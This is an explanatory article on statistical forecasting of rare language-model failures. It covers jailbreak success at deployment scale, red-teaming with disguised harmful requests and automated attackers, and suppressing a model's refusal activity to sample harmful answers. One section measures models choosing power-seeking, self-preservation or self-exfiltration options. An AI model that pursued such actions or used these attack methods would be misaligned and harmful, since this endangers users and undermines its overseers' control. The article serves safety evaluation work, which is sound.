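# Using forecasts of rare language model behaviors to rank behaviors, compare models and allocate red-teaming budgets

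## The paper and how its forecasts work

Developers test a language model on far fewer queries before release than it receives afterward. An evaluation might cover a few thousand queries, while ChatGPT's users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. If one query in ten million triggers a dangerous answer, the evaluation will almost certainly miss it, but traffic on ChatGPT's scale would include about 250 such queries a day. Forecasting rare behaviors means using the small test to predict which behaviors will appear in deployment, including ones that never appeared in the test.

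In February 2025, Erik Jones, Meg Tong and eight co-authors proposed a way to make such forecasts in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025), a paper from the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic. One of the co-authors, William Fithian, is a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley (American Statistical Association, 2025).

### From a query to a measure of risk

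A language model picks its words at random, weighted by probabilities it computes, so the same query can sometimes produce a refusal and sometimes a harmful answer. The *elicitation probability* of a query, written p, is the probability that one sampled answer to it shows the behavior in question. A query that draws 3 harmful answers in 1,000 attempts has an elicitation probability of about 0.003. Elicitation probabilities are useful even when the tester has seen no harmful answers. A query with a probability of one in a million is much more likely to produce a harmful answer than one with a probability of one in a trillion, though both will almost certainly look safe after a single try.

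Jones and colleagues summarize the elicitation probabilities of many queries in three ways.

*Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. If five queries have probabilities of 0.0001, 0.0005, 0.001, 0.002 and 0.03, the worst-query risk is 0.03.

*Behavior frequency* is the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold τ. With τ set at 0.5, it is the fraction of queries that produce the behavior more than half the time. If 20 queries in 100,000 do so, the behavior frequency is 0.0002.

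*Aggregate risk* is the probability that at least one of n queries, each answered once, produces the behavior. It equals one minus the product of all the (1 − p) terms. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. This averages one harmful output per day, and the chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%, while the worst-query risk is one in a million. A deployment can therefore be nearly certain to produce a harmful answer even when no single query is likely to. Jones and colleagues found high aggregate risk of this kind in their data.

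### The Gumbel-tail method

The forecast uses a transformed version of p, the *elicitation score* ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. The score is about −2.6 for a probability of one in a million, −1.5 for one in a hundred, 0.37 for one half and 2.3 for 0.9. When the tester plots the scores of the worst queries against the logarithm of the number of queries, the points tend to fall on a straight line. The tester makes the forecast by drawing that line and extending it.

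1. Take m test queries from the same source as the queries expected in deployment, and compute the elicitation score of each. Here m is the *evaluation size*.
2. Keep the ten highest scores, and give the i-th highest a rarity of i/(m + 1). In a test of 1,000 queries the top score stands for one query in 1,001, and the tenth for about one in 100.
3. Fit a straight line through those ten points by ordinary least squares: ln S = aψ + b, where S is the fraction of queries that score above ψ. Higher scores are rarer, so a is negative.
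4. Choose the *deployment size* n, the larger number of queries that the forecast is for. Its worst query should sit near the score that one query in n exceeds, so set S to 1/n and solve for the score: Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.
5. Convert the score back into a probability with p = exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

The original paper has a sign error in the formula in step 4. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the correct formula. It also gives the rarity rule in step 2, which Jones and colleagues don't state. Schwarzer and Niekum recovered that rule by checking candidate rules against a published plot.

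It is often easier to think of the same line as ψ(n) = α + β ln n, with slope β = −1/a and intercept α = −b/a. Call it the *tail line*. Suppose a test of 1,000 queries gives a slope of 0.2 and an intercept of −3.38. (These numbers are invented for illustration.) Every tenfold increase in queries then adds 0.46 to the worst score:

| Number of queries n | Forecast score ψ(n) | Forecast worst-query risk |
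|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −2.00 | 0.0006 |
| 10,000 | −1.54 | 0.009 |
| 100,000 | −1.08 | 0.05 |
| 1,000,000 | −0.62 | 0.16 |
| 10,000,000 | −0.16 | 0.31 |

The worst query in the test succeeds only six times in ten thousand, but the forecast worst query succeeds almost a third of the time. The line also gives the behavior frequency. The threshold τ = 0.5 corresponds to a score of 0.37, and putting that score into the equation of step 3 gives a frequency of about one query in 140 million.

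The forecast depends heavily on ten points. In a test of 1,000 queries, they range from one query in 100 to one in 1,000, a single factor of ten, and a forecast for 100,000 queries extends the line by two more factors of ten. If the slope in the example had been 0.25 instead of 0.2, with the same score at 1,000 queries, the forecast at 100,000 would have been nearly twice as high. Even a perfect line would sometimes give wrong forecasts, because the worst of n real queries depends on which queries arrive.

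### Why a straight line

The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as the highest flood in a century. Under its central theorem, if the suitably rescaled maximum of many independent draws from one distribution converges as the number of draws grows, its limit belongs to one of three families. One family arises from heavy-tailed distributions, which keep producing enormous outliers, and another from certain distributions with an upper limit. The third, the Gumbel family, arises from a broad range of other distributions, including the normal and exponential.

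In the upper tail of a Gumbel distribution, the fraction of draws above a given level falls by nearly the same factor for each equal step up in level, so the logarithm of that fraction falls along a nearly straight line. A Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β puts a fraction 1 − exp(−e^(−(x−μ)/β)) of its draws above x. For large x, the inner exponential is tiny, so this fraction is close to e^(−(x−μ)/β) and its logarithm is close to (μ − x)/β, a line with slope −1/β.

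This doesn't prove that elicitation scores belong to the Gumbel family, but Jones and colleagues offer an analogy for why they might. During training, the logarithm of a language model's average loss falls roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the computing power used. −ln p is the loss on one particular answer, and searching through more queries for the one that best elicits that answer resembles using more computing power for optimization. If the analogy holds, −ln p for the worst query shrinks as a power of n, and the tail line is that power law in logarithmic form. The analogy is a heuristic, so the real support for the method has to come from how well its forecasts do.

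According to Schwarzer and Niekum, the extended line is right only if the logarithm of S stays close to linear all the way out to the deployment size and the test contains the kinds of query that will score highest in deployment. The first condition fails for several familiar distributions, including the normal distribution, even though its maxima approach the Gumbel family in the limit. The second fails if the highest-scoring kind of attack is common enough to turn up among a million queries but too rare to turn up among a thousand, because the ten points then don't reflect that attack.

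Anthropic's plain-language account of the work, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold it is further down. The comparison also illustrates the method's weakness, because many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops abruptly, and readings taken above that layer don't reveal it.

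### The misuse experiment

The main test of the method uses requests for dangerous information. Jones and colleagues chose 19 biological and chemical substances and wrote one question about each. For each question, they generated 100,000 different queries meant to draw out the answer, using a language model without the usual training to refuse. They discarded any query that contained the key term of the answer, since a real attacker would not know it yet.

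Deciding what counts as a harmful answer is hard because correct instructions can take countless forms, so the experiment used three stand-ins. The first was a fixed sentence containing the information. The model's word probabilities give the exact probability of this sentence without any sampling, which makes it practical to score 100,000 queries. However, any paraphrase counts as a miss, and the probabilities are very small. The second was a single informative keyword from that sentence. Keywords are much more probable than whole sentences, so they are suitable for measuring behavior frequency, which depends on how many queries pass a probability threshold between 0.1 and 0.9.

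The third stand-in, useful instructions in any wording, comes closest to what a developer worries about. There is no shortcut for calculating its probability, so Jones and colleagues sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, and counted the share that contained a keyword specific to the substance. They took 100 answers per query, or 500 where almost no query had produced such an answer, and cut the number of queries to 10,000. They tested only substances for which no query in a first batch had succeeded half the time. For worst-query risk, the average *log error*, meaning the gap between forecast and true value in powers of ten, was 0.17, so a typical forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that deployment would be no worse than the worst test query gave a log error of 0.47. In the cases where the worst query's probability stayed below 0.5 in the test and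 rose above it in deployment, the forecast predicted the rise 75% of the time.

With 100 sampled answers per query, however, the smallest probability above zero that a tester can record is 1%. Angell and colleagues regard the reliance on a handcrafted target sentence as a limitation of the original work, and address it by drawing answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweighting them to match the real one. They can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) presents another direct estimator of rare-event probabilities as complementary to the forecasts, since its estimates could serve as their inputs. Both approaches would provide better points for fitting the tail line, but neither replaces it.

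The largest set of results concerns the fixed sentences. Jones and colleagues repeatedly split the queries into an evaluation set of 100 to 1,000 and a deployment set of 10,000 to 90,000. They made a forecast from the evaluation set and compared it with the true worst query in the deployment set. Their baseline was a *log-normal* forecast, which fits a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and estimates the extreme value from the curve's tail. Ordinary queries largely determine the shape of that curve, whereas the Gumbel-tail method uses only the top ten queries.

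Averaged over all settings, the log error on worst-query risk was 1.7 for the Gumbel-tail method and 2.4 for the baseline. The Gumbel-tail forecast fell within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. An average log error of 1.7 means missing by a factor of about 50, so if both figures cover the same forecasts, a minority of very bad misses must be raising the average. The remaining 28% would have to be wrong by at least three and a half powers of ten on average. An error of a factor of ten is tolerable when the true probability is one in a billion, but much less so when it is one in twenty.

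Increasing the number of evaluation queries from 100 to 1,000 cut the average log error of the Gumbel-tail method by 0.68, but that of the baseline by only 0.08. Jones and colleagues conjecture that with more queries, the ten highest scores are more likely to lie in the extreme tail, where the theory applies. Anthropic reports that 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 came within a factor of ten. The remaining errors are partly systematic, and their direction matters when forecasts are compared.

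The method could be most useful to a developer for such comparisons. Forecasts for several undesired behaviors could show which will appear first as use grows, and forecasts for two models could show which is riskier at scale. Forecasts could also guide *automated red-teaming*, in which one language model writes queries meant to make another misbehave, by helping the developer choose which query-writing model to spend the budget on. Jones and colleagues tested only the last of these decisions, by checking how often the model chosen using the forecasts was the one that found the worse query. For ranking behaviors and comparing models, they published forecasts and error figures but did not test whether the forecasts put the behaviors or models in the right order.

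## Predicting which undesired behavior appears first

A developer worried about several behaviors may have time to fix only some of them before release. Ranking them by their worst test queries can mislead, because a behavior that looks mild in a test of 1,000 queries can overtake the others by the time the model has received a million. The tail line captures this growth, so it can give a different order from the raw test scores.

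Suppose a behavior counts as having appeared when its tail line reaches a chosen threshold τ, such as an elicitation probability of 0.5. Behavior B then appears before behavior A if B's line reaches τ at a smaller number of queries. If ψ_τ is the elicitation score that corresponds to the threshold, the line ψ(n) = α + β ln n reaches it when

ln n = (ψ_τ − α)/β.

This n is also one divided by the forecast behavior frequency. If one query in 17 million passes the threshold, the first such query should arrive after roughly 17 million queries.

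### When two tail lines cross

Two invented behaviors, A and B, have the tail lines ψ = −2.5 + 0.10 ln n and ψ = −3.8 + 0.25 ln n. B's line starts lower but rises faster as n grows.

| Number of queries n | Worst-query risk, A | Worst-query risk, B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0022 | 0.00035 |
| 10,000 | 0.008 | 0.011 |
| 100,000 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.09 | 0.45 |

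At 1,000 queries, A looks about six times worse than B, so a developer who relied on this test alone would fix A first. But the lines cross near 5,800 queries. B reaches a probability of 0.5 at about 17 million queries, while A reaches it at about 2.8 trillion, roughly 160,000 times as many.

The order depends on the threshold. The two lines meet at a probability of about 0.006, and A appears first for any threshold below that. With τ = 0.001, A appears at about 290 queries and B at about 1,750.

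Which behavior appears first also depends on how often each kind of query arrives. The n in a tail line is the number of queries like those in the test for that behavior, not all of the model's traffic. If only one message in 1,000 is the kind of query that could trigger B, B appears after about 17 billion messages. To compare two behaviors, the developer has to express both forecasts in terms of total traffic.

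Aggregate risk can give yet another order. Suppose every query has a probability of 10^−5 of producing behavior C, while one query in a million always produces behavior D and the others never do. After 100,000 queries, the chance of having seen C at least once is 63%, and the chance of having seen D is only about 10%. C is more likely to appear first, but only D can cross τ = 0.5, which it does the first time a query produces it. Aggregate risk gives the more useful order if one harmful answer would be a catastrophe, but the threshold matters more if the danger is that someone finds a reliable prompt and shares it.

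Jones and colleagues forecast aggregate risk by sampling elicitation probabilities at random. They draw from the test data for ordinary queries and from the line fitted to the tail for rarer ones. With 1,000 test queries, their forecasts had an average log error of 1.3, compared with 2.5 for the log-normal baseline.

### How large the errors are

The results on behavior frequency matter most for ranking, because an error in a behavior's forecast frequency also makes the forecast of when it first appears wrong. If the forecast frequency is ten times too high, the behavior is forecast to appear ten times too early.

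In the misuse experiment, Jones and colleagues drew 1,000 random test sets for each of the 19 substances and forecast what fraction of queries would push the keyword's probability above thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. They made forecasts only where that fraction was below 1/m, too rare to show up reliably in a test of m queries. The average log error was 0.84 with 100 test queries and 0.76 with 1,000, equivalent to being off by a factor of six or seven. The baseline was off by 3.3 to 4.0 orders of magnitude on average, and its error grew with the size of the test.

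The baseline does badly here because a small error in the highest scores becomes a large error in frequency. The formula for ln n divides by the slope, which is usually well below one. For example, raising A's line by 0.1 makes A appear 2.7 times sooner, while the same shift makes B appear 1.5 times sooner.

Averaging the forecasts over all the random test sets with the same settings cut the log error of the Gumbel-tail method to about 0.38. Roughly half of the error therefore came from chance in which queries were sampled. A developer can't easily get this improvement, because the 1,000 test sets came from a pool of about 100,000 queries per substance, far more data than a single test uses. When Jones and colleagues counted useful instructions in any wording instead of using keyword probabilities, the log error was 0.76 for single forecasts and 0.52 for averaged ones.

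All of these forecasts concern dangerous information. A separate experiment covers three behaviors that a developer might want to rank: power-seeking, self-preservation (avoiding being taken offline) and self-exfiltration (moving the model's weights or other important information elsewhere). Jones and colleagues used queries that were not attacks. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), an Anthropic model, write about 100,000 *system prompts*, the standing instructions a company uses to set a model's role. The prompts combined 21 domains, such as sales and medicine, with 15 tones and several levels of detail.

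The same model wrote 107 two-choice questions, 41 on power-seeking and 33 on each of the other behaviors. In an example from Anthropic, the power-seeking choice is to create new policies and the alternative is to analyze existing ones. The elicitation probability is the probability that the tested model picks the misaligned choice under a given system prompt.

On individual questions, the forecasts of worst-query risk were off by 0.05 in probability on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. The advantage was smaller when no system prompt in the test had pushed the probability above 0.5, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. In those cases, the errors were 0.14 for the forecasts and 0.18 for the baseline. For behavior frequency, the average log error was 1.05, compared with 4.10 for the baseline, and averaging over test sets again roughly halved it.

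The experiment provides limited evidence about real misbehavior. Jones and colleagues note that the questions are synthetic and that a model's multiple-choice answers might not match its behavior on open-ended prompts. The tested model also wrote the system prompts and questions, so the range of situations may be narrower than in real use.

The repeated-sampling test on Claude 3.5 Haiku also measured how well the forecasts predict whether a behavior will cross a threshold at all. The forecasts predicted 75% of the rises above a probability of 0.5. When such a rise occurred, their average error was 0.16, compared with 0.57 for assuming that the worst test query would remain the worst. Jones and colleagues do not report how often the forecasts predicted a rise that never came. Ranking behaviors requires both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, because a missed rise puts a behavior too late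 in the order and a false alarm puts one too early.

### How far apart two behaviors must be

Jones and colleagues did not measure how well their forecasts ranked behaviors. They could have compared their forecasts with the frequencies they measured and counted how often the forecasts put a pair of substances or questions in the right order.

The errors of the individual forecasts give a rough estimate of the chance of predicting the order of two behaviors correctly. If the errors for the two behaviors are independent and follow a bell curve centered on zero on the log scale, that chance depends on how many times sooner one behavior actually appears than the other.

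| Forecasts | Average log error | Correct order, 10 times sooner | Correct order, 100 times sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, single test | 0.80 | 76% | 92% |
| Misuse, averaged | 0.38 | 93% | over 99% |
| Misaligned actions, single test | 1.05 | 71% | 86% |
| Misaligned actions, averaged | 0.54 | 85% | 98% |

With a single test, two behaviors need to be about 100 times apart before we can put much trust in their order. A tenfold difference is weak evidence at best. Errors that both behaviors share would cancel and make the order more reliable, while occasional very large misses would make it less reliable. The percentages also apply only over the range that the experiments covered, which was at most 1,000 times the size of the test. The invented behaviors A and B are more than 100,000 times apart, but B appears at 17 million queries, which is outside that range for a test of 1,000 queries.

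### Reversals by chance

Knowing both tail lines exactly would not settle the order, because luck decides which queries arrive. Suppose two behaviors have tail lines with the same slope β, and one line lies above the other by a gap Δ. The chance that all n queries score below some level x is about exp(−nS(x)), where S(x) is the fraction of queries that score above x. For a straight tail, this means that the highest score follows a Gumbel distribution with its location on the tail line and a scale of β. The difference between two independent Gumbel variables with the same scale follows a logistic distribution, so the behavior with the higher line produces the higher maximum with probability

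1/(1 + exp(−Δ/β)).

When Δ = β, the predicted order is correct 73% of the time. For it to be correct 90% of the time, Δ must be about 2.2β.

With equal slopes, a gap of Δ means that queries above any given score are r = exp(Δ/β) times as common for one behavior as for the other, and the formula simplifies to r/(r + 1). This is also the probability that the more common behavior is the first to produce a query above the threshold, even if the slopes differ, provided r is the ratio for queries above that threshold. If such queries are ten times as common for B as for A, B comes first 91% of the time.

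Chance alone therefore reverses the order of two behaviors about 9% of the time when one is ten times as likely as the other, while forecast error reverses it about 24% of the time in the table's first row. Both calculations assume that the behaviors are independent. That may not hold in the misaligned-action experiment, which used the same system prompts for all three behaviors, because a prompt that sets up an aggressive persona might raise every score together.

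### Biases that differ between behaviors

A bias that affected every behavior equally would do little harm to a ranking. Schwarzer and Niekum show why the bias can vary. They split the gap between the forecast and the actual highest score into three parts, plus a remainder:

forecast − actual maximum ≈ rank term + curvature term − occupancy term.

The *rank term* is the error that remains even when the tail is perfectly straight. It arises because the ten highest test scores are random, while the method assigns each a fixed rarity. On average, those scores are rarer than the method assumes, especially the top one. The method also makes the line too steep because it regresses rarity on score and then solves for the score.

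For large tests with ten fitted points, the average rank term equals the slope of the tail times (0.061 + 0.318 ln R), where R is the deployment size divided by the evaluation size. At R = 100, the term is about 1.53 times the slope. For the invented behaviors, the forecasts overpredict A's score by 0.15 and B's by 0.38, so subtracting one forecast from the other doesn't remove the bias.

The average forecast at R = 100 matches the highest score expected from 4.6 times as many queries, whatever the slope. This can reverse a comparison at a fixed deployment size. With 100 test queries and 2,000 deployment queries, the average forecast ranks B above A, although A has the higher expected maximum. The order in which the lines reach a threshold is more reliable. If both tails are straight and both tests are the same size, the bias makes both behaviors appear too early but doesn't change their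 order in the average forecasts. If one behavior gets a larger test than the other, that order can change.

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, an earlier version of Schwarzer and Niekum's paper, describes overprediction as the favorable direction for safety. That is reasonable for a single risk estimate, but in a ranking, overpredicting one behavior can draw attention away from a more urgent one. Forecasts tended to be too high in the misaligned-action experiment, where only 24% of those for individual questions were too low.

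Random variation in the rank term is larger than its average. With 44 test inputs and 891 deployment inputs, Schwarzer and Niekum calculate a mean squared error of 10.4 in units of the squared slope, of which bias accounts for 1.0. The typical random error is therefore about three slopes. They also prove that any forecast that uses the same ten scores, and shifts and rescales with them, has a mean squared error of at least 5.1, so a better formula would help but leave much of the noise.

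The *curvature term* reflects bending in the tail. The forecast is too high if the highest scores grow more slowly than a straight line, and too low if they grow faster. When the tails of two behaviors bend in opposite directions, the errors move their forecasts further apart or closer together, and the bending may be hard to see in the ten fitted points.

The *occupancy term* covers the error from missing a rare kind of query in the test. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses an especially effective trick. A test of 1,000 queries has about a 90% chance of containing no such query, while a deployment of 100,000 almost certainly contains several. If the test misses them, the forecast is too low, possibly by a lot. This is the most dangerous error for a ranking because it can put the behavior with the hidden weakness at the bottom of the list. More careful line fitting can't correct it if the ordinary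 queries carry no information about the trick.

Underprediction also occurs on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum tested eleven language models on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a large collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. They scored each prompt by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven models, whereas the rank term alone would usually make it too high.

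They also compared the tails of four scores on WildChat: the reply's length, its toxicity according to an automated classifier, the probability of an offensive first word, and the average improbability of the reply's words according to a small language model. In a straight tail, each equal increase in score eliminates the same share of the remaining conversations. That share grew near the top of all four tails, but only slowly for average improbability. The change occurred at higher scores than the simulated test sets reached, so a line fitted to the test scores would not reflect it and would tend to overestimate how common scores beyond that point are.

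Because tails differ in this way, a single correction for all behaviors would not repair a ranking. Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis suggests refitting each line with more than ten points as a check. The extra points should mostly reduce noise if the tail is nearly straight, but they can make the forecast worse if it is curved or mixed. If two behaviors swap ranks when the number of points changes, the test has not established which will appear first.

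## Comparing the risk of two models at deployment scale

A developer may need to know whether a new model is safer than the one it would replace, or which of two models to build a product on. To compare them, the developer chooses one behavior, one source of queries and one deployment size n, then forecasts each model's worst-query risk. The model with the higher forecast is riskier for that behavior, query source and deployment size.

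The case for comparing forecasts instead of test results depends on five premises:

1. Two models can both pass a small test even though one of them will produce the behavior in deployment.
2. Risk can grow faster with n for one model than for the other, so their tail lines can cross and the safer model in testing can be the riskier one in use.
3. The elicitation probability measures the same thing in both models.
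4. The test queries resemble the ones that each model will receive.
5. The forecast errors are small compared with the gap between the models.

Premises 1 and 2 are the reason to forecast. If any of the other three premises is false, the forecasts can rank the models wrongly.

### What Jones and colleagues measured

Jones and colleagues could have tested whether their forecasts rank models correctly, but they did not. They forecast the worst-query risk of the fixed harmful sentences for four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model behind each (the model before it was trained to be an assistant). They also knew the true worst query in each deployment set. Four models make six pairs, so 19 substances would have given 114 comparisons for each combination of test size and deployment size. Instead, they averaged the errors over all four models. Their tables break the errors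 down by number of queries but not by model, so we can't tell whether the method works equally well on each. The other experiments can't be used to compare models because each set of forecasts covered only one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) for misaligned actions and Claude 3.5 Haiku for useful instructions.

Comparing two models combines the errors of both forecasts. Since 72% of the fixed-sentence forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth, both forecasts in a pair would be that close only about half the time if their errors were independent. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, that would rise to about three-quarters of the time. Even when both forecasts are that close, they are certain to rank the models correctly only if the true risks differ by more than a factor of 100, because one forecast could be ten times too high and the other ten times too low.

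Testing both models on the same queries should reduce the error in the comparison, since a sample with unusually dangerous queries would raise both forecasts. This helps only to the extent that the same queries are dangerous for both models. Sharing queries also doesn't remove the method's upward bias, which is larger for the model with the steeper tail line.

### How small tests hide differences

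The best evidence for the first premise comes from Angell and colleagues, who gave five open models 313 undisguised harmful requests from a benchmark called StrongREJECT. They first generated one answer per request from each model with *greedy decoding*, in which the model always picks its most probable next word. They then randomly sampled 10,000 answers per request from each model, more than 15 million in total, and used another model to judge which were harmful.

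| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tie under greedy decoding, with each answering five requests harmfully. Llama looks safer at 100 answers per request. On a subset of 100 requests, it gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of them, compared with 17% for Qwen. Angell and colleagues report that the two models switch order after 1,000 answers per request. They describe no other change of rank, and the other three models keep their places in the table.

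This experiment varies the number of answers per query, whereas a tail line describes what happens as the number of queries grows. A query that produces harm at least once in 10,000 answers usually has an elicitation probability of around one in 10,000 or more. The last column is therefore roughly a behavior frequency at that threshold, and it doesn't show which model's worst query is more dangerous.

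Two models with the same average failure rate can pose different risks when requests are repeated, because their failures may be spread differently across requests. Suppose both models give harmful answers 20% of the time. If one always fails on a fifth of the requests and never on the rest, repeating the requests won't raise the share that get a harmful answer above 20%. If the other fails 20% of the time on every request, nearly all of them will get at least one harmful answer within 50 attempts.

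Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a milder version of this within single models. They ran two Llama 2 chat models on 100 harmful requests, sampling 49 answers per request under each of 49 settings. The average success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words), but the share of requests with at least one success rose with temperature. Testing two models at different temperatures could therefore create or hide a gap between them.

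Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, reports that repeated sampling changed the ranking of four models, and that models with similar benchmark scores differed up to twofold in their failure rates. This is weaker evidence because Broadwater doesn't publish the ranks, and the benchmark-style score gives refusals half marks, so the two rankings partly measure different things. The average share of failing answers also has the same expected value with three answers per prompt as with 100, so extra answers make the average less noisy but don't by themselves change which model has the higher true rate.

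### A small ranking test

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) published figures in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* that can be used to check directly whether forecasts rank models correctly, although they did not do this themselves. They attacked GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B with 159 harmful requests, disguising each request anew at every attempt. From 100 attempts per request, they forecast the share of requests that would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. This share is the aggregate risk averaged over the requests.

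Their method fits a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for probabilities, to the requests' success rates instead of using a tail line. The share of requests that have not yet succeeded then falls as a power of the number of attempts.

| Source of disguised requests | Judge | GPT-4.1-mini: actual (forecast) | Llama-3.1-8B: actual (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | HarmBench classifier | 75.2% (74.3%) | 100.0% (100.0%) |
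| ADV-LLM | LLM classifier | 72.2% (70.0%) | 99.3% (99.8%) |
| Random text changes | HarmBench classifier | 92.6% (89.4%) | 97.6% (96.4%) |
| Random text changes | LLM classifier | 88.6% (82.5%) | 88.0% (88.9%) |
| Jailbreak-R1 | HarmBench classifier | 100.0% (99.7%) | 98.7% (96.4%) |
| Jailbreak-R1 | LLM classifier | 98.4% (97.9%) | 92.7% (90.6%) |

The forecasts rank the two models correctly in five of the six rows, and the one error is on a near tie. A naive baseline, which assumes that each request's success rate in the test is its true rate, ranks them correctly in all six, although its average error is about seven times as large. In the two rows with random text changes, the baseline underestimates both models by nearly the same amount, so the errors cancel. In the other four, it underestimates the safer model by about 10 to 12 percentage points more than the riskier one, which exaggerates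 the gap but keeps the order. A more accurate forecast of each model's risk therefore does not guarantee a better ranking. However, six rows with two models are far too few to establish which method ranks models better, and the forecasts extend to only ten times the scale of the test.

In the table, neither model is safer against every attack. GPT-4.1-mini is much safer against ADV-LLM, probably in part because this version of ADV-LLM was trained on Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the Llama model under attack. Llama is safer against Jailbreak-R1. With random text changes, which model is safer depends on the judge.

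### Measuring the same thing in both models

The fixed target sentences that Jones and colleagues used are a doubtful basis for comparing models, because a low probability for one exact sentence may reflect a model's style rather than its safety. This is an inference that they did not test. Suppose two models comply equally often, but one opens its answers with the target's first words 10% of the time and the other does so only 0.1% of the time, because it usually starts with a friendly preamble. The second model will look about 100 times safer.

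The keyword measure avoids some of this problem because it starts from an answer that already contains the sentence up to the keyword. But it skips the point where a model would normally refuse, so a model that lacks the harmful knowledge may score better than one that has it but would refuse to share it. Sampling whole answers and judging their content is the fairest of the three proxies for harm, if the judge treats both models alike.

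Chouldechova and colleagues show how a judge can create a false safety gap. If the judge catches a share t of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, a model with true failure rate p has an expected measured rate of

tp + f(1 − p).

In one example, two systems each fail half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured failure rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems.

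The problem is worse for rare behaviors. Suppose both models fail once in 10,000 answers and the judge catches every failure, but it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 from the first model and one in 100 from the second. The measured rates are then about 0.0011 and 0.0101, so the second model looks nine times as risky. The Gumbel-tail method may amplify such errors because it keeps only the ten highest scores, which are the most likely to include false alarms. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes one likely source of false alarms, incoherent answers that repeat words from the request and can score highly without helping anyone. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model to detect this kind of bias.

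### Choosing the queries

Small changes in wording can alter a comparison completely. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3, a model from xAI, write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, with no attempt to trick the target model. The probability of a harmful answer often shifted by several orders of magnitude. They give these figures for two randomly chosen requests:

| Request | Wording | Phi-4 | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
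|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demeaning someone over their gender | Original | 5 × 10^−12 | 1.4 × 10^−7 | 0 |
| | Worst of 25 rewordings | 0.0015 | 0.0014 | 0.14 |
| Spreading xenophobia | Original | 9.3 × 10^−7 | 1.3 × 10^−7 | 0.0002 |
| | Worst of 25 rewordings | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.45 |

On the first request, Qwen goes from the lowest estimate to the highest. On the second, Phi-4 looks about seven times as risky as Llama with the original wording but less risky after rewording. Here the order of the models changes as the number of queries grows, as the second premise requires. However, the evidence comes from only two requests, and the smallest estimates are unreliable.

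Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), raise a related objection to the work of Jones and colleagues. How the worst-query risk grows may depend more on how harmfulness varies across the prompts in a dataset than on how a model's answers vary in a given situation. A dataset with a few very effective prompts and many weak ones could produce a steep tail line for almost any model.

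The objection is less damaging to a comparison than to a single forecast. If two models receive the same queries and one has a steeper line, the difference must come from the models or from sampling error. But it may disappear or reverse on other queries. Feng and colleagues treat their fitted curves as properties of the dataset and attack method. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluations, also warns against treating a curve of success against attempts as a property of the model alone.

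Two deployed models can receive different queries, and different numbers of them. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same source, but they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to a model and that users may put more capable models to new uses. A shared query set shows which model is safer under the same use, but to find out which deployment will cause more harm, the developer needs a separate query set and value of n for each model.

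### Cheaper estimates of elicitation probability

Judging millions of answers is too expensive for routine comparisons. Jones and colleagues suggest one way to reduce the expense without access to a model's internals. The forecast uses only the ten highest scores, so the tester can stop sampling answers early for queries that clearly won't produce one of them.

Angell and colleagues draw answers from an unsafe version of the model and reweight them, a technique known as *importance sampling*. They create the unsafe version by weakening the internal pattern of activity associated with refusal. If this version is 1,000 times as likely as the real model to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. To keep the unsafe version close to the real model, the researchers can blend the two models' word probabilities or let the real model take over after the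 opening words. Their estimates match those from ordinary sampling but require 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

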